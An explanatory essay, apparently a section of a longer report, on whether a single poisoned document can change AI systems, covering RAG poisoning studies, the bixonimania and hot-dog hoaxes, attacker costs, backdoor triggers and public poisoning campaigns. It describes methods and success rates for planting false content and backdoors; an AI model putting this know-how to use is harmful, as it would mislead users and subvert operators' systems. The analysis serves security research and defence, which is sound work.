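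1. A program called a retriever turns the question and every document into lists of numbers and scores how similar they are.
2. It picks the documents with the highest scores, often the top five.
3. The language model receives those documents together with the question and writes an answer from them.

If a rival has uploaded a brochure that falsely reports a recall, and the brochure is among the five documents retrieved, the model may repeat the claim. A chatbot that searches the web works in much the same way, with a search engine as the retriever.

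### Why one document can be enough

In a RAG system, one document can be a fifth of the retrieved text that the model reads just before it answers, whereas a single text supplied about a thousandth of one update in the Pythia training experiments. Developers also want the model to rely on retrieved text, because it is meant to correct or update what the model learned in training.

The false brochure's influence depends on how many other documents deal with the same question. Adding a million unrelated brochures to the store would hardly weaken it, since the retriever would pass over them. BGR's *You Can Easily Trick AI Chatbots Like ChatGPT And Gemini* uses the term "data voids" for questions on which a search finds little reliable material. Data voids resemble the unused column in the linear spam filter, where no clean record counteracted the poisoned one.

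Removing the brochure ends the effect because the model's weights never changed. On the web, the effect can outlast the page because search engines store extracts of pages. Solis, in *Confirmed*, tested ChatGPT on a newly published page and concluded that it had answered from a stored search extract without opening the page. A false claim could therefore persist until the search engine updates its copy, and longer if other pages have repeated it.

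The attack has to pass two stages, so its chance of success is

$$P(\text{success})=P(\text{retrieved})\times P(\text{adopted}\mid\text{retrieved})$$

where "adopted" means that the model gives the attacker's answer.

### Testing a lone document

Chang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *One Shot Dominance*, tested both stages together. They took 100 questions from each of three standard question sets. For each question, they chose a wrong answer and wrote one document to support it. The retriever searched the question sets' full collections, which contain millions of documents, and passed the top five to one of six language models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. Averaged over the models, the attack succeeded on 87.0% of questions from HotpotQA, 81.5% from MS-MARCO and 77.8% from Natural Questions.

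Earlier attacks did much worse when limited to one document, with average success rates 22 to 47 percentage points lower. Chang and colleagues' reasons why a lone document often fails include that a model tends to give an answer that several of the retrieved documents share, and one that agrees with what it learned in training. In their example, a false document named Nagorno-Karabakh as the answer to a question about a declaration of independence. The other documents and the model's own knowledge all pointed to Kosovo, and the attack failed.

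Their scoring favored the attacker. An attempt counted as a success if the attacker's answer appeared anywhere in the model's output, so a reply that mentioned the false answer only to reject it would have counted.

Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ToxicRAG*, used a stricter test. A second language model judged whether the system had adopted the false answer, and whether it had avoided that answer before the attack. They also allowed one document per target question, but they put the documents for all 100 questions into the same collection, and most of their collections were tiny:

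| Question set | Clean passages | Poisoned share of the collection | Poisoned documents among the five retrieved, on average | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 115–127 | about 45% | 2.4 | 86–91% |
| HotpotQA | 200 | 33% | 2.1 | 74–80% |
| MS-MARCO | 9,139 | 1.1% | 0.7 | 61–63% |

The test in the first row differs greatly from an attack with one document. Each question had only one or two genuine passages, and on average more than one of the five retrieved documents was a false one written for another question. The single false document written for a question was therefore rarely retrieved alongside several genuine sources that agreed with one another, the obstacle that Chang and colleagues describe.

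The MS-MARCO results show more clearly how the two stages combine. The retriever found at least one poisoned document for 66% of the questions, and the attack succeeded on about 62%, so the model adopted the false answer roughly 94% of the time when a poisoned document was retrieved. Retrieval alone is not enough, since an older attack, PoisonedRAG, got a document retrieved for 88% of questions but succeeded on only 34% to 43%.

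Lu and colleagues also tried larger HotpotQA collections, with 1,000 to 100,000 clean documents, and report that their attack's success varied less than that of one older attack. But they added documents at random, and most would have been about other subjects, so the false document faced little extra competition.

Their percentages are also imprecise. With the same model, retriever and settings, the attack succeeded on 88% of questions from the Natural Questions dataset in the main comparison and 71% in a separate test of retrievers. That gap is about three times what randomly sampling 100 questions would typically produce. The software didn't reliably select the same questions for each run, which may explain some of the gap.

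When another team reran the attack from *One Shot Dominance*, it succeeded on 67% to 70% of HotpotQA questions and 53% to 61% of MS-MARCO questions. Both results are well below the original figures, even though the rerun used far smaller document collections. The two teams used different models, retrievers and scoring, so it is hard to tell which difference lowered the success rate.

In both studies the attacker knew the target question in advance. Lu and colleagues used only small models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and tested no defences. Chang and colleagues tested two defences and report that their poisoned documents got past both more often than earlier attacks did. Neither team attacked a live service, but other people have planted false pages for commercial chatbots to find.

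### A disease that doesn't exist

The best-known case is bixonimania, a disease invented by Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team to see whether chatbots would repeat it. It supposedly makes the eyelids sore and discoloured after too much blue light from screens. *Nature* reported the story in April 2026. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, which draws on that report, the team published two posts on the blogging site Medium and two papers on a preprint server, a site for research that has not yet been reviewed.

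The papers were obvious fakes to anyone who read them. The lead author's name means roughly "lying loser", the acknowledgements thanked colleagues aboard the Starship Enterprise, and at least one paper stated that it was entirely made up. Another clue was the word "mania", a psychiatric term that would not appear in the name of an eye condition.

In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "indeed an intriguing and relatively rare condition". Google's Gemini attributed it to blue light and advised seeing an ophthalmologist. Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search, gave its prevalence as one person in 90,000, as Hindustan Times' *Scientifically Speaking* recounts. ChatGPT assessed whether users' symptoms matched the disease.

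Some of these answers came from questions that named the disease, and others from questions that only described symptoms. Osmanovic Thunström told Scientific American, in *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, that when she gave only symptoms, the chatbot first suggested conjunctivitis, allergies and other real conditions. It suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled those out and mentioned long hours in front of a screen.

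Three dermatologists also cited one of the fake preprints in a paper on dark circles around the eyes, which the peer-reviewed journal *Cureus* published. The editor withdrew the paper on 30 March 2026. According to the notice (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2026, in *Retraction*), the reason was three irrelevant references, one of them to a fictitious disease, and the dermatologists disagreed. Before the withdrawal, a chatbot that searched for the disease could find a peer-reviewed article that treated it as real, and deleting the original blog posts would not have removed that article.

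### Training, live search or invention

Osmanovic Thunström designed the experiment to show how training data shape a chatbot's answers, and she points to Common Crawl as the start of that process. But she also mentions that chatbots take in information from the internet in real time. The false pages could have affected the answers through training, live lookup, or both.

Judging by the dates, the earliest answer very likely came from live search. The Greek newspaper To Vima's *Πάσχετε από bixonimania;* (2026) dates Copilot's reply to 13 April 2024. The first preprint appeared on 26 April, according to Straight Arrow News' *The truth behind a medical condition that never existed*, so neither preprint can have caused that reply. Only the blog posts were online, and the first was about four weeks old. If training were the cause, someone would have had to collect the post, train a model on it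 and release the model within those four weeks. Copilot was part of Microsoft's search engine, Bing, and could have found the post in seconds.

A third explanation, which requires no false page, is that chatbots sometimes confidently describe something that doesn't exist because the user's question assumes it does. The "indeed" in Copilot's reply suggests that the user had already named the disease and perhaps described it. This explanation is much less likely when a chatbot brings up "bixonimania" in response to symptoms alone.

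Training is a more plausible cause of later answers, because by 2025 developers had had time to train models on pages from the spring of 2024. Smithsonian magazine suggests that ChatGPT could still have offered the diagnosis that year.

The chatbots' answers changed after the story came out. In May 2026, Straight Arrow News asked Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT about dark circles and sore eyes, and none of them mentioned bixonimania. When asked about it directly, all three described it as not a real disease. By then, a live search would have found many articles about the hoax, so the answers could have changed without retraining. The companies may also have corrected their systems by hand.

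About a month after the *Nature* report, ChatGPT gave the Hindustan Times columnist a different reply, saying that it didn't recognise the word and that it might be a typo or a joke. The model seems not to have searched for the word, since a search would have turned up the *Nature* story, and not to have learned it in training either. The columnist instead took the reply as a sign that the system had "wised up". The reply is weak evidence against training as the cause, because it is a single answer from one version of ChatGPT.

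### A test that would separate them

An outsider can't tell whether an answer came from a web search or from training just by asking a chatbot, because chatbots don't search for every question. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web. So Why Don't They?* explains that an automatic system controls when they search, and that the companies don't disclose how it works. A chatbot's explanation of where it found something isn't reliable evidence either, because the model generates it the same way as any other answer.

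A proper test would start with a page about an invented disease, including a detail nobody could guess, such as a prevalence of one in 83,412. The tester would then ask the same model about the disease many times, both with and without search. Developers can often turn search on or off through a programming interface. Price (2025), in the preprint *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI*, describes one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that searched the web for every query.

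The three explanations predict different results:

| Test | Learned in training | Found by live search | Invented on the spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for the odd detail with search off | Sometimes correct | Wrong | Wrong |
| Ask for it with search on | Sometimes correct | Usually correct | Wrong |
| Ask a model trained before the page existed, with search off | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Delete the page and all stored copies, then ask with search on | Still sometimes correct | Wrong | Wrong |
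| Ask whether a second disease, which nobody has published, is real | No false description | No false description | A confident false description |

The second disease is the control. If a chatbot describes three in ten such diseases as real when a user names them, we learn little from a confident answer about bixonimania.

Training and search may also reinforce each other, since a model trained on text containing the word may more readily accept a web page about it. To test this, researchers would need to train one model with the page and one without it, then question each with search on and off. The two routes reinforce each other if training on the page and finding it through search together raise the rate of false answers by more than their separate effects would predict. Only someone who can train the model could run this version of the test.

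In her interview, Osmanovic Thunström doesn't mention switching search off, and her experiment wasn't designed to separate the effects of training and search. Even if it had shown an effect from training, bixonimania would not have been a case of one-sample poisoning, because the team deliberately published four documents and the *Cureus* paper added a fifth.

### One page about hot dogs

A cleaner case involved a single page. In February 2026, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain spent 20 minutes writing an article for his personal website called "The best tech journalists at eating hot dogs". It ranked him first, based on a South Dakota championship that never took place. SoylentNews' *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*, which reposts his BBC account, reports that ChatGPT, Gemini and the AI answers in Google Search all repeated the claim to people who asked. They did so in less than 24 hours,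 according to The News International's *You can easily trick AI into spreading lies, experts warn*, and the chatbots cited his article as their source.

The speed and the citations leave little doubt that live search was the cause. Germain also says he targeted search because experts had told him chatbots are easier to fool when they look things up. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, he says his website didn't get much traffic.

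Germain had also picked a data void, a topic on which almost nothing else had been published. Presumably nobody else had ever ranked technology journalists by how many hot dogs they can eat, so nothing contradicted him until the BBC published his account. In a comment dated 25 February, under a blog post about the case, a reader quoted an answer from the chatbot Grok that named Germain as the "self-proclaimed" champion and described his article as deliberately fake.

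Other attempts suggest that success depends heavily on the subject. Southern (2026), in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, reports that researchers posted about an invented concept on sites that AI search tools often cite. Four tools cited it within a week, but posts on other topics mostly had no effect. This fits the idea that a false page does best when there are no competing pages, though the researchers used several sites instead of one page.

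Marketplace's *How easy is it to game AI search results?* (2026) mentions a more worrying example, in which a researcher invented a deodorant brand and got ChatGPT to recommend it over real ones. Thousands of pages already discuss deodorants, so this wasn't a data void in the usual sense. It would be strong evidence for single-document attacks if one page was enough, but that isn't clear.

ChatGPT's choice of sources may help such pages. In a study by the marketing firm Ahrefs, reported by BGR, about 67% of the sources ChatGPT used for recommendations were blogs and online lists. Nearly 80% of the more than 1,000 blog posts ChatGPT cited had been updated that year, so a new page may have an advantage over an older, better one. Google told the BBC that the ranking systems behind its AI answers keep results "99% spam-free", but such an average is a poor guide to questions that only one page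 answers.

### Whether this counts as one-sample poisoning

Some commentators describe these cases as poisoned training. The security writer Schneier (2026) titled his blog post about the hot-dog article *Poisoning AI Training Data*, and the Hindustan Times column calls bixonimania "data poisoning". If these labels were right, Germain's experiment would be strong evidence that one-sample poisoning is practical, since one easily made page changed the answers of several leading products within a day.

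But nothing suggests that any model trained on Germain's page before giving those answers, so the case isn't one-sample poisoning. A search engine found the page, and the models repeated it. The experiments described earlier in which a single document appeared once in a language model's training are far less encouraging for an attacker, and Germain's result doesn't change their findings.

A person who gets a false answer about a medicine may not care whether it came from a web page or a training record, so it is fair to worry about single web pages. For chatbots that search, the evidence that one page can do harm is already much better than the evidence for one training record. But whoever has to fix the problem needs to know where the false answer came from. Training a model with differential privacy would not have stopped it from repeating the hot-dog claim, because differential privacy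 limits what the model learns in training and has no effect on the pages it retrieves afterwards.

Some defences carry over in a modified form. Lu and colleagues mention RobustRAG, which has the model consider each retrieved document separately and then combines the results. As with partition-and-vote training, a single false document can control only one of the results. This could protect the answer about the pump if four accurate documents also discuss its safety record. It would not have helped with the hot-dog championship, because there was only one document to consult.

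A false page written for today's search results may also be in next year's web crawl, and so may any article that someone writes after reading a chatbot's answer based on the page. If a later model is trained on that crawl, it is as unlikely to learn anything from the page as from any other single document.

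## What an attacker must know, spend and gain

Germain could tell within a day that his hot-dog page had worked, because anyone can ask a chatbot a question. Poisoning a training record is usually harder. The attacker has to design the record for a system they can't see, find out whether it had any effect, and turn that effect into something they want. How hard this is depends on the attacker's knowledge and access. *FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) therefore proposes a risk assessment in which the system's owner fills in a questionnaire for one type of attacker at a time, such as an employee, a customer or an outsider.

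### What an outsider can find out

To use the proof for linear classifiers, the attacker needs safe estimates of the number $n$ of clean records, the length $R$ of the longest one, the constant $C$ and the largest score $B$. An employee on the right team could look these up, but an outsider has to guess. Some guesses are easier than others because the LIBLINEAR library sets $C$ to 1 by default and an image format fixes the range of each pixel.

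The number of records is much harder to guess. In the survey of 271 practitioners by Grosse and colleagues, common answers ranged from a few hundred to as many as 100 million. An outsider with no better information has to assume a high figure, and the record's required length grows roughly in proportion to it. Assuming 100 million when the true number is 100,000 makes the record about 1,000 times as long as the proof requires. The attacker can avoid this problem by using an unused column, but has to know that the column exists. Grosse and colleagues point out that makers of malware detectors keep secret how they turn a file into numbers.

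The survey also suggests that many real datasets have few numbers per record. About 27% of respondents had between 10 and 100. A random direction is least likely to be nearly perpendicular to the clean records in such data.

An attacker who lacks the training data can collect similar data, train a substitute model and design the poison against that model. Cinà and colleagues describe this as realistic, because poison made for one model can also work on another. The poison often works less well on the other model, as in the benchmark of feature collisions.

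Pretrained models make it easier to guess which network a victim uses. In the survey, 48.1% of respondents said they fine-tuned someone else's model on their own data. An outsider attempting an attack like the one on the dog-and-fish classifier could try the few most popular networks in turn.

### Using the trigger and checking the result

To use a backdoor, an attacker must be able to send the system an input. In the same survey, 39.5% of respondents said outsiders could query their model, and 48.1% said they couldn't. Among the few whose training data was open to outsiders, about 13 of 18 also accepted outside inputs, so an outsider who can poison such a system can often trigger the backdoor too.

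The attacker also needs to see outputs to check that the backdoor works. If it almost always works, the attacker can confirm this by comparing the results of ten junk messages with the trigger and ten without it. A weak backdoor can take hundreds of tests, and each one gives the operator another chance to notice the trigger. Among the respondents, 15.6% allowed fewer than 100 queries and about as many set no limit. Another 7.4% let outsiders send inputs but showed them no outputs.

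An attacker often can't tell which part of a real system made a decision. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) describes Facebook's spam detection as a series of layers that combine machine learning with other techniques. The final decision depends on several layers and isn't immediate. If a spammer backdoored one layer but another still blocked every message, the spammer might wrongly conclude that the backdoor had failed.

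The firm bidding for the contract gets even less feedback. It can't see the company's junk folder, and it learns only who won.

### Fooling a clean model instead

Anyone who can add a trigger to an input can also alter the input in other ways, and may be able to fool an unpoisoned model. Researchers call this evasion, and if it works, the attacker doesn't need to poison the training data. In the survey, outsiders had the access needed for evasion without seeing inside the model in 34.6% of cases, compared with 4.7% for backdoors.

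The linear classifier shows when this objection succeeds. Suppose that a message scores −3, so the attacker has to raise its score by 3. Let $w$ be the clean model's list of weights. The most efficient change points in the same direction as $w$ and has a length of

$$\frac{3}{\|w\|}$$

An attacker who doesn't know the weights can pick a random direction. In $d$ dimensions, a typical random direction has only $1/\sqrt d$ of the effect of the best direction, so the change must be about $\sqrt d$ times as long. It also has an even chance of lowering the score instead of raising it.

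Take the earlier example with 784 dimensions, clean records no longer than 1 and scores between −3 and 3. If some clean record scores 3, $\|w\|$ must be at least 3. With $\|w\|=3$, the lengths are:

| What the attacker has | Length of the change to the input |
|---|---|
| Full knowledge of the weights | 1 |
| One poisoned record of length 1 that ends with a score of 1 | 3 |
| No knowledge and no poisoning | about 28, if the score moves the right way |
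| One poisoned record of length 170, as the proof requires | up to 510 |

The last row weakens the proof's practical importance, because an attacker who can send a change of length 510 doesn't need a poisoned record. They could send a clean model two copies of the message, one with a random change of that length and the other with the exact opposite change. One of the two would get through for about 96% of random directions.

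The second row supports the other side, because an attacker with a short record needs a change only three times as long as someone who knows every weight, and about a ninth as long as someone guessing blindly. In effect, poisoning replaces knowing the weights, because the attacker has chosen one direction in which the model will respond. The proof doesn't guarantee that a record of length 1 will reach a score of 1, but in Peinemann and colleagues' experiments, records of ordinary length were enough on three of the seven datasets.

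The gain from poisoning should be measured against the best change the attacker could make to an input without poisoning the model. A clean model ignores a trigger in an unused column, so testing the same trigger on clean and poisoned models can overstate that gain. For example, a spammer who can add "quincunx" to a junk message six times could instead add six words that legitimate mail often contains, which might get the message past a clean filter.

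Evidence from practice suggests that attackers who understand their field can often find such changes. Apruzzese and colleagues examined web pages that a commercial detector of phishing (fake pages that steal passwords) was unsure about. There were about 9,000 such pages in July 2022 alone. Most were unlike anything in the training data. In a small sample of the rest, they found tricks known for decades. They also studied a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector whose workings the contestants couldn't see. The winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing.

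Hundreds of queries would exceed the limits on many systems, and some systems, such as network intrusion detectors, which look for attacks in a network's traffic, accept no outside queries. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) notes that outsiders aren't meant to query these detectors and can't see their gradients. The traffic measurements also depend on one another, so an attacker can't change each one freely. The paper does support the objection in one respect, because it reports an argument that the most practical attacks are simple blind changes that need no knowledge of the model.

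*Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) argues that evasion is especially impractical against detectors that keep changing. A modified input that fooled last month's model may not fool this month's. A poisoned record could work better against such detectors, since an operator who keeps old records will train each new model on it. If the operator regularly discards old records, the backdoor will probably disappear.

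The objection is therefore strongest for spam filters, phishing detectors and other systems where outsiders can write almost anything and try repeatedly. Poisoning is more useful to an attacker who has tight limits on inputs, can make few queries, and wants one small change that works on many inputs.

Poisoning also has a clear advantage when the attacker doesn't control the input. The bidding firm can't edit its competitor's bid, so it can't use evasion. The folder-path trigger that Hu and colleagues tested has the same advantage, because users may type the path themselves. Their rare-string trigger lacks this advantage, because an attacker who can place the string where an agent will read it could try writing a plain malicious instruction there instead.

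### What the attack is worth

Apruzzese and colleagues argue that real attackers choose the cheapest way to reach their goal, but there is little research on which way that is. They found 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Only three gave a cost in money, and those counted only expenses. None of the 88 counted people's time.

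A rough calculation for the bidding firm shows why cheap attacks aren't always attractive. Suppose that the contract would bring a profit of $100,000, that the firm has a 30% chance of winning it, and that losing the competitor's bid in the junk folder would raise this to 60%. With the 2% overall chance of success from the opening section, the expected gain is

$$0.02\times0.3\times\$100{,}000=\$600$$

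The email costs almost nothing to send, but the advertisement names the competitor and its staff, and it comes from another bidder. If there is a 2% chance that the company works out what happened and disqualifies the firm, the expected loss is also $600, before any legal penalty. Someone at the company might also notice that an expected bid hasn't arrived and ask for it again.

A spammer has less to lose from a failed attempt and can use a working backdoor thousands of times. For a fraudster, one successful input might be enough. Some attackers don't want money. Exame's *Ele criou um fórum no Reddit para sabotar o negócio bilionário* (2026) quotes the moderator of r/PoisonAI, a forum for misleading AI search tools, as saying that he created the forum only because he hates generative AI.

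### Why stop at one record?

Most of the work in a poisoning attack goes into learning about the target, designing the record and finding a way to submit it. Further records usually take little extra work. Suppose that this preparation takes 40 hours and each record takes another five minutes. An attack with one record then takes just over 40 hours, and one with 50 records takes about 44. In the fine-tuning formula of Souly and colleagues, going from one poisoned record to 50 in a dataset of 1,000 raises the attack success rate from 0.2% to 86%. A sensible attacker would therefore submit more than one record, because stopping at one saves only about 10% of the work and loses nearly all of the effect.

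Extra poisoned records are also cheap in pretraining. *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* (Anand, 2026) warns businesses that fewer than 300 poisoned files can mislead a language model. An attacker who automates the writing can easily produce that many. Buying expired domains makes extra records cheaper still, because one purchase can give the attacker control of thousands of images.

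One document can be enough, but several work better. Help Net Security's *Using Reddit to manipulate AI search results is surprisingly easy* (2026) describes researchers' tests of planted comments on AI agents that search the web. When an agent retrieved about 13 words of planted text about a fictional product, the product appeared in 38% to 51% of answers. Spreading the message over several sources raised this to as much as 62%.

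The main reason to stop at one is the risk of getting caught. If each record has an independent 1% chance of leading the operator back to the attacker, 50 records have a combined chance of

$$1-0.99^{50}\approx39\%$$

An employee who would lose their job if caught might prefer a weaker attack with a 1% risk of detection. A single record also avoids defences that look for groups of similar records.

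In a few settings, one record is a real limit, because a second would cost far more than the first:

- **One account.** A shop might accept one review per product from each verified buyer. A second review then requires another identity and another purchase. This makes extra records more expensive but not impossible, since attackers can create or buy accounts.
- **One patient.** A hospital may keep one file per person, and a patient can't easily become two people. But the patient controls only some of the answers in the file, while doctors record the diagnosis. It is also hard to see what most patients would gain by changing how a model treats others.
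- **One transaction.** Someone who sells a house at a false price creates one misleading record for a model that estimates house prices. A second record would need another sale, with its own taxes and fees.
- **One contribution under review.** A volunteer may get one odd addition to a public dataset past its maintainers, but a second might lead them to re-examine the first.

The house sale is probably the most worrying case. If similar houses rarely sell, few genuine records would counteract the false one, and the owner of a similar house could use an inflated estimate to borrow more. The limit is firm in the patient's case, and an attacker would have little motive.

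### What practitioners report

*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022), an earlier survey of 139 practitioners, is a rare source of reports of attacks by people working in companies that use AI. About 17% said that someone had circumvented their AI systems, but only five described something that the researchers classed as an attack on machine learning. Two of the five described poisoning. One wrote only about systems "being retrained to provide false outputs". The other described staff at a partner company who feared that automation would replace them and delayed or sabotaged the labelling of training data.

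The sabotage is a believable case of poisoning, with a clear motive and easy access. But nothing in the description suggests that it is limited to a single record, and professional data labelers handle many.

Respondents who considered poisoning irrelevant to them most often said that outsiders had no access to their data (14 replies). Eight doubted that anyone would be motivated to attack, and five relied on people checking the data. These judgements about their own systems could be wrong, since closed datasets often contain public material.

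Respondents couldn't always tell an attack from an accident. One described a model that got worse because a single malware family had flooded its training data, and blamed a badly configured filter. Nine other replies about circumventions were too vague to classify.

### Incident records and public campaigns

Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, for attacks that used specially altered inputs or computed gradients, and found none. They weren't looking for poisoning, so the database may still contain cases of it. They wrote "We cannot prove it (yet)" about whether real attackers compute gradients.

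Lists of real attacks also need careful reading. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed cases that others had presented as real, mostly from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Academics had carried out some of these attacks without malice, sometimes against systems in use, and it was unclear who else would want to.

Cinà and colleagues give two examples of poisoning in practice. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which was designed to learn from its users, picked up offensive statements, and extremists submitted pictures of portable ovens with an antisemitic label to manipulate Google's image search. Both examples involved repeated contributions, as did the attacks on Gmail's spam filter. The image search case may not be a training attack, because a search engine can return a mislabelled picture without training a model on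 it.

The most openly declared campaign also depends on volume. Poison Fountain, the service whose text Zhang and colleagues looked for in web crawls, started in January 2026. Landymore (2026) reports in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* that its operators ask website owners to hide links to its material in their pages for crawlers to follow. They promise a "practically endless stream" of poisoned data, mainly code with logic errors, and say they want to damage AI systems. An unnamed source told The Register, a technology news site, that the project's members work for major US AI companies.

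A single record would be useless for this purpose, because the campaign needs many website owners to join and a lot of its text to pass developers' filters. Landymore notes that nobody yet knew how many would join or how easily AI companies could remove the material. Common Crawl stored very little from the project's own feed in the first half of 2026, although copies on other websites could add to that amount.

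The forum r/PoisonAI also relies on posting in bulk. Exame reports 34,000 members in August 2026, while AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) gives 46,000 followers. The forum's best-known success, getting a false report of a president's death into DuckDuckGo's AI answers, relied on live search. Jacobs' *Spammers are flooding Reddit with fake posts* describes companies that also post in bulk to get AI tools to recommend their products.

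### Why silence proves little

None of these surveys, reviews and reports describes a confirmed attack in which a single training record changed a deployed system. This is weak evidence that no such attack has happened, because the victim would have to notice a narrow fault, trace it to one record and make the finding public.

Suppose that victims notice 10% of successful attacks, trace 10% of those to the record, and publish 20% of the cases they trace. The chance that any one attack becomes public is then

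$$0.1\times0.1\times0.2=0.002$$

or one in 500. Even after 500 successful attacks, there would be a 37% chance that nobody had published a single case. These percentages are guesses, but a backdoor that leaves ordinary accuracy unchanged would give most operators no reason to investigate.

A lack of reports is stronger evidence against attacks with conspicuous effects, since someone would probably notice and report them. The reports about Gmail, Tay and the Reddit forum show that large or noisy attempts become public, and those attackers relied on many contributions.
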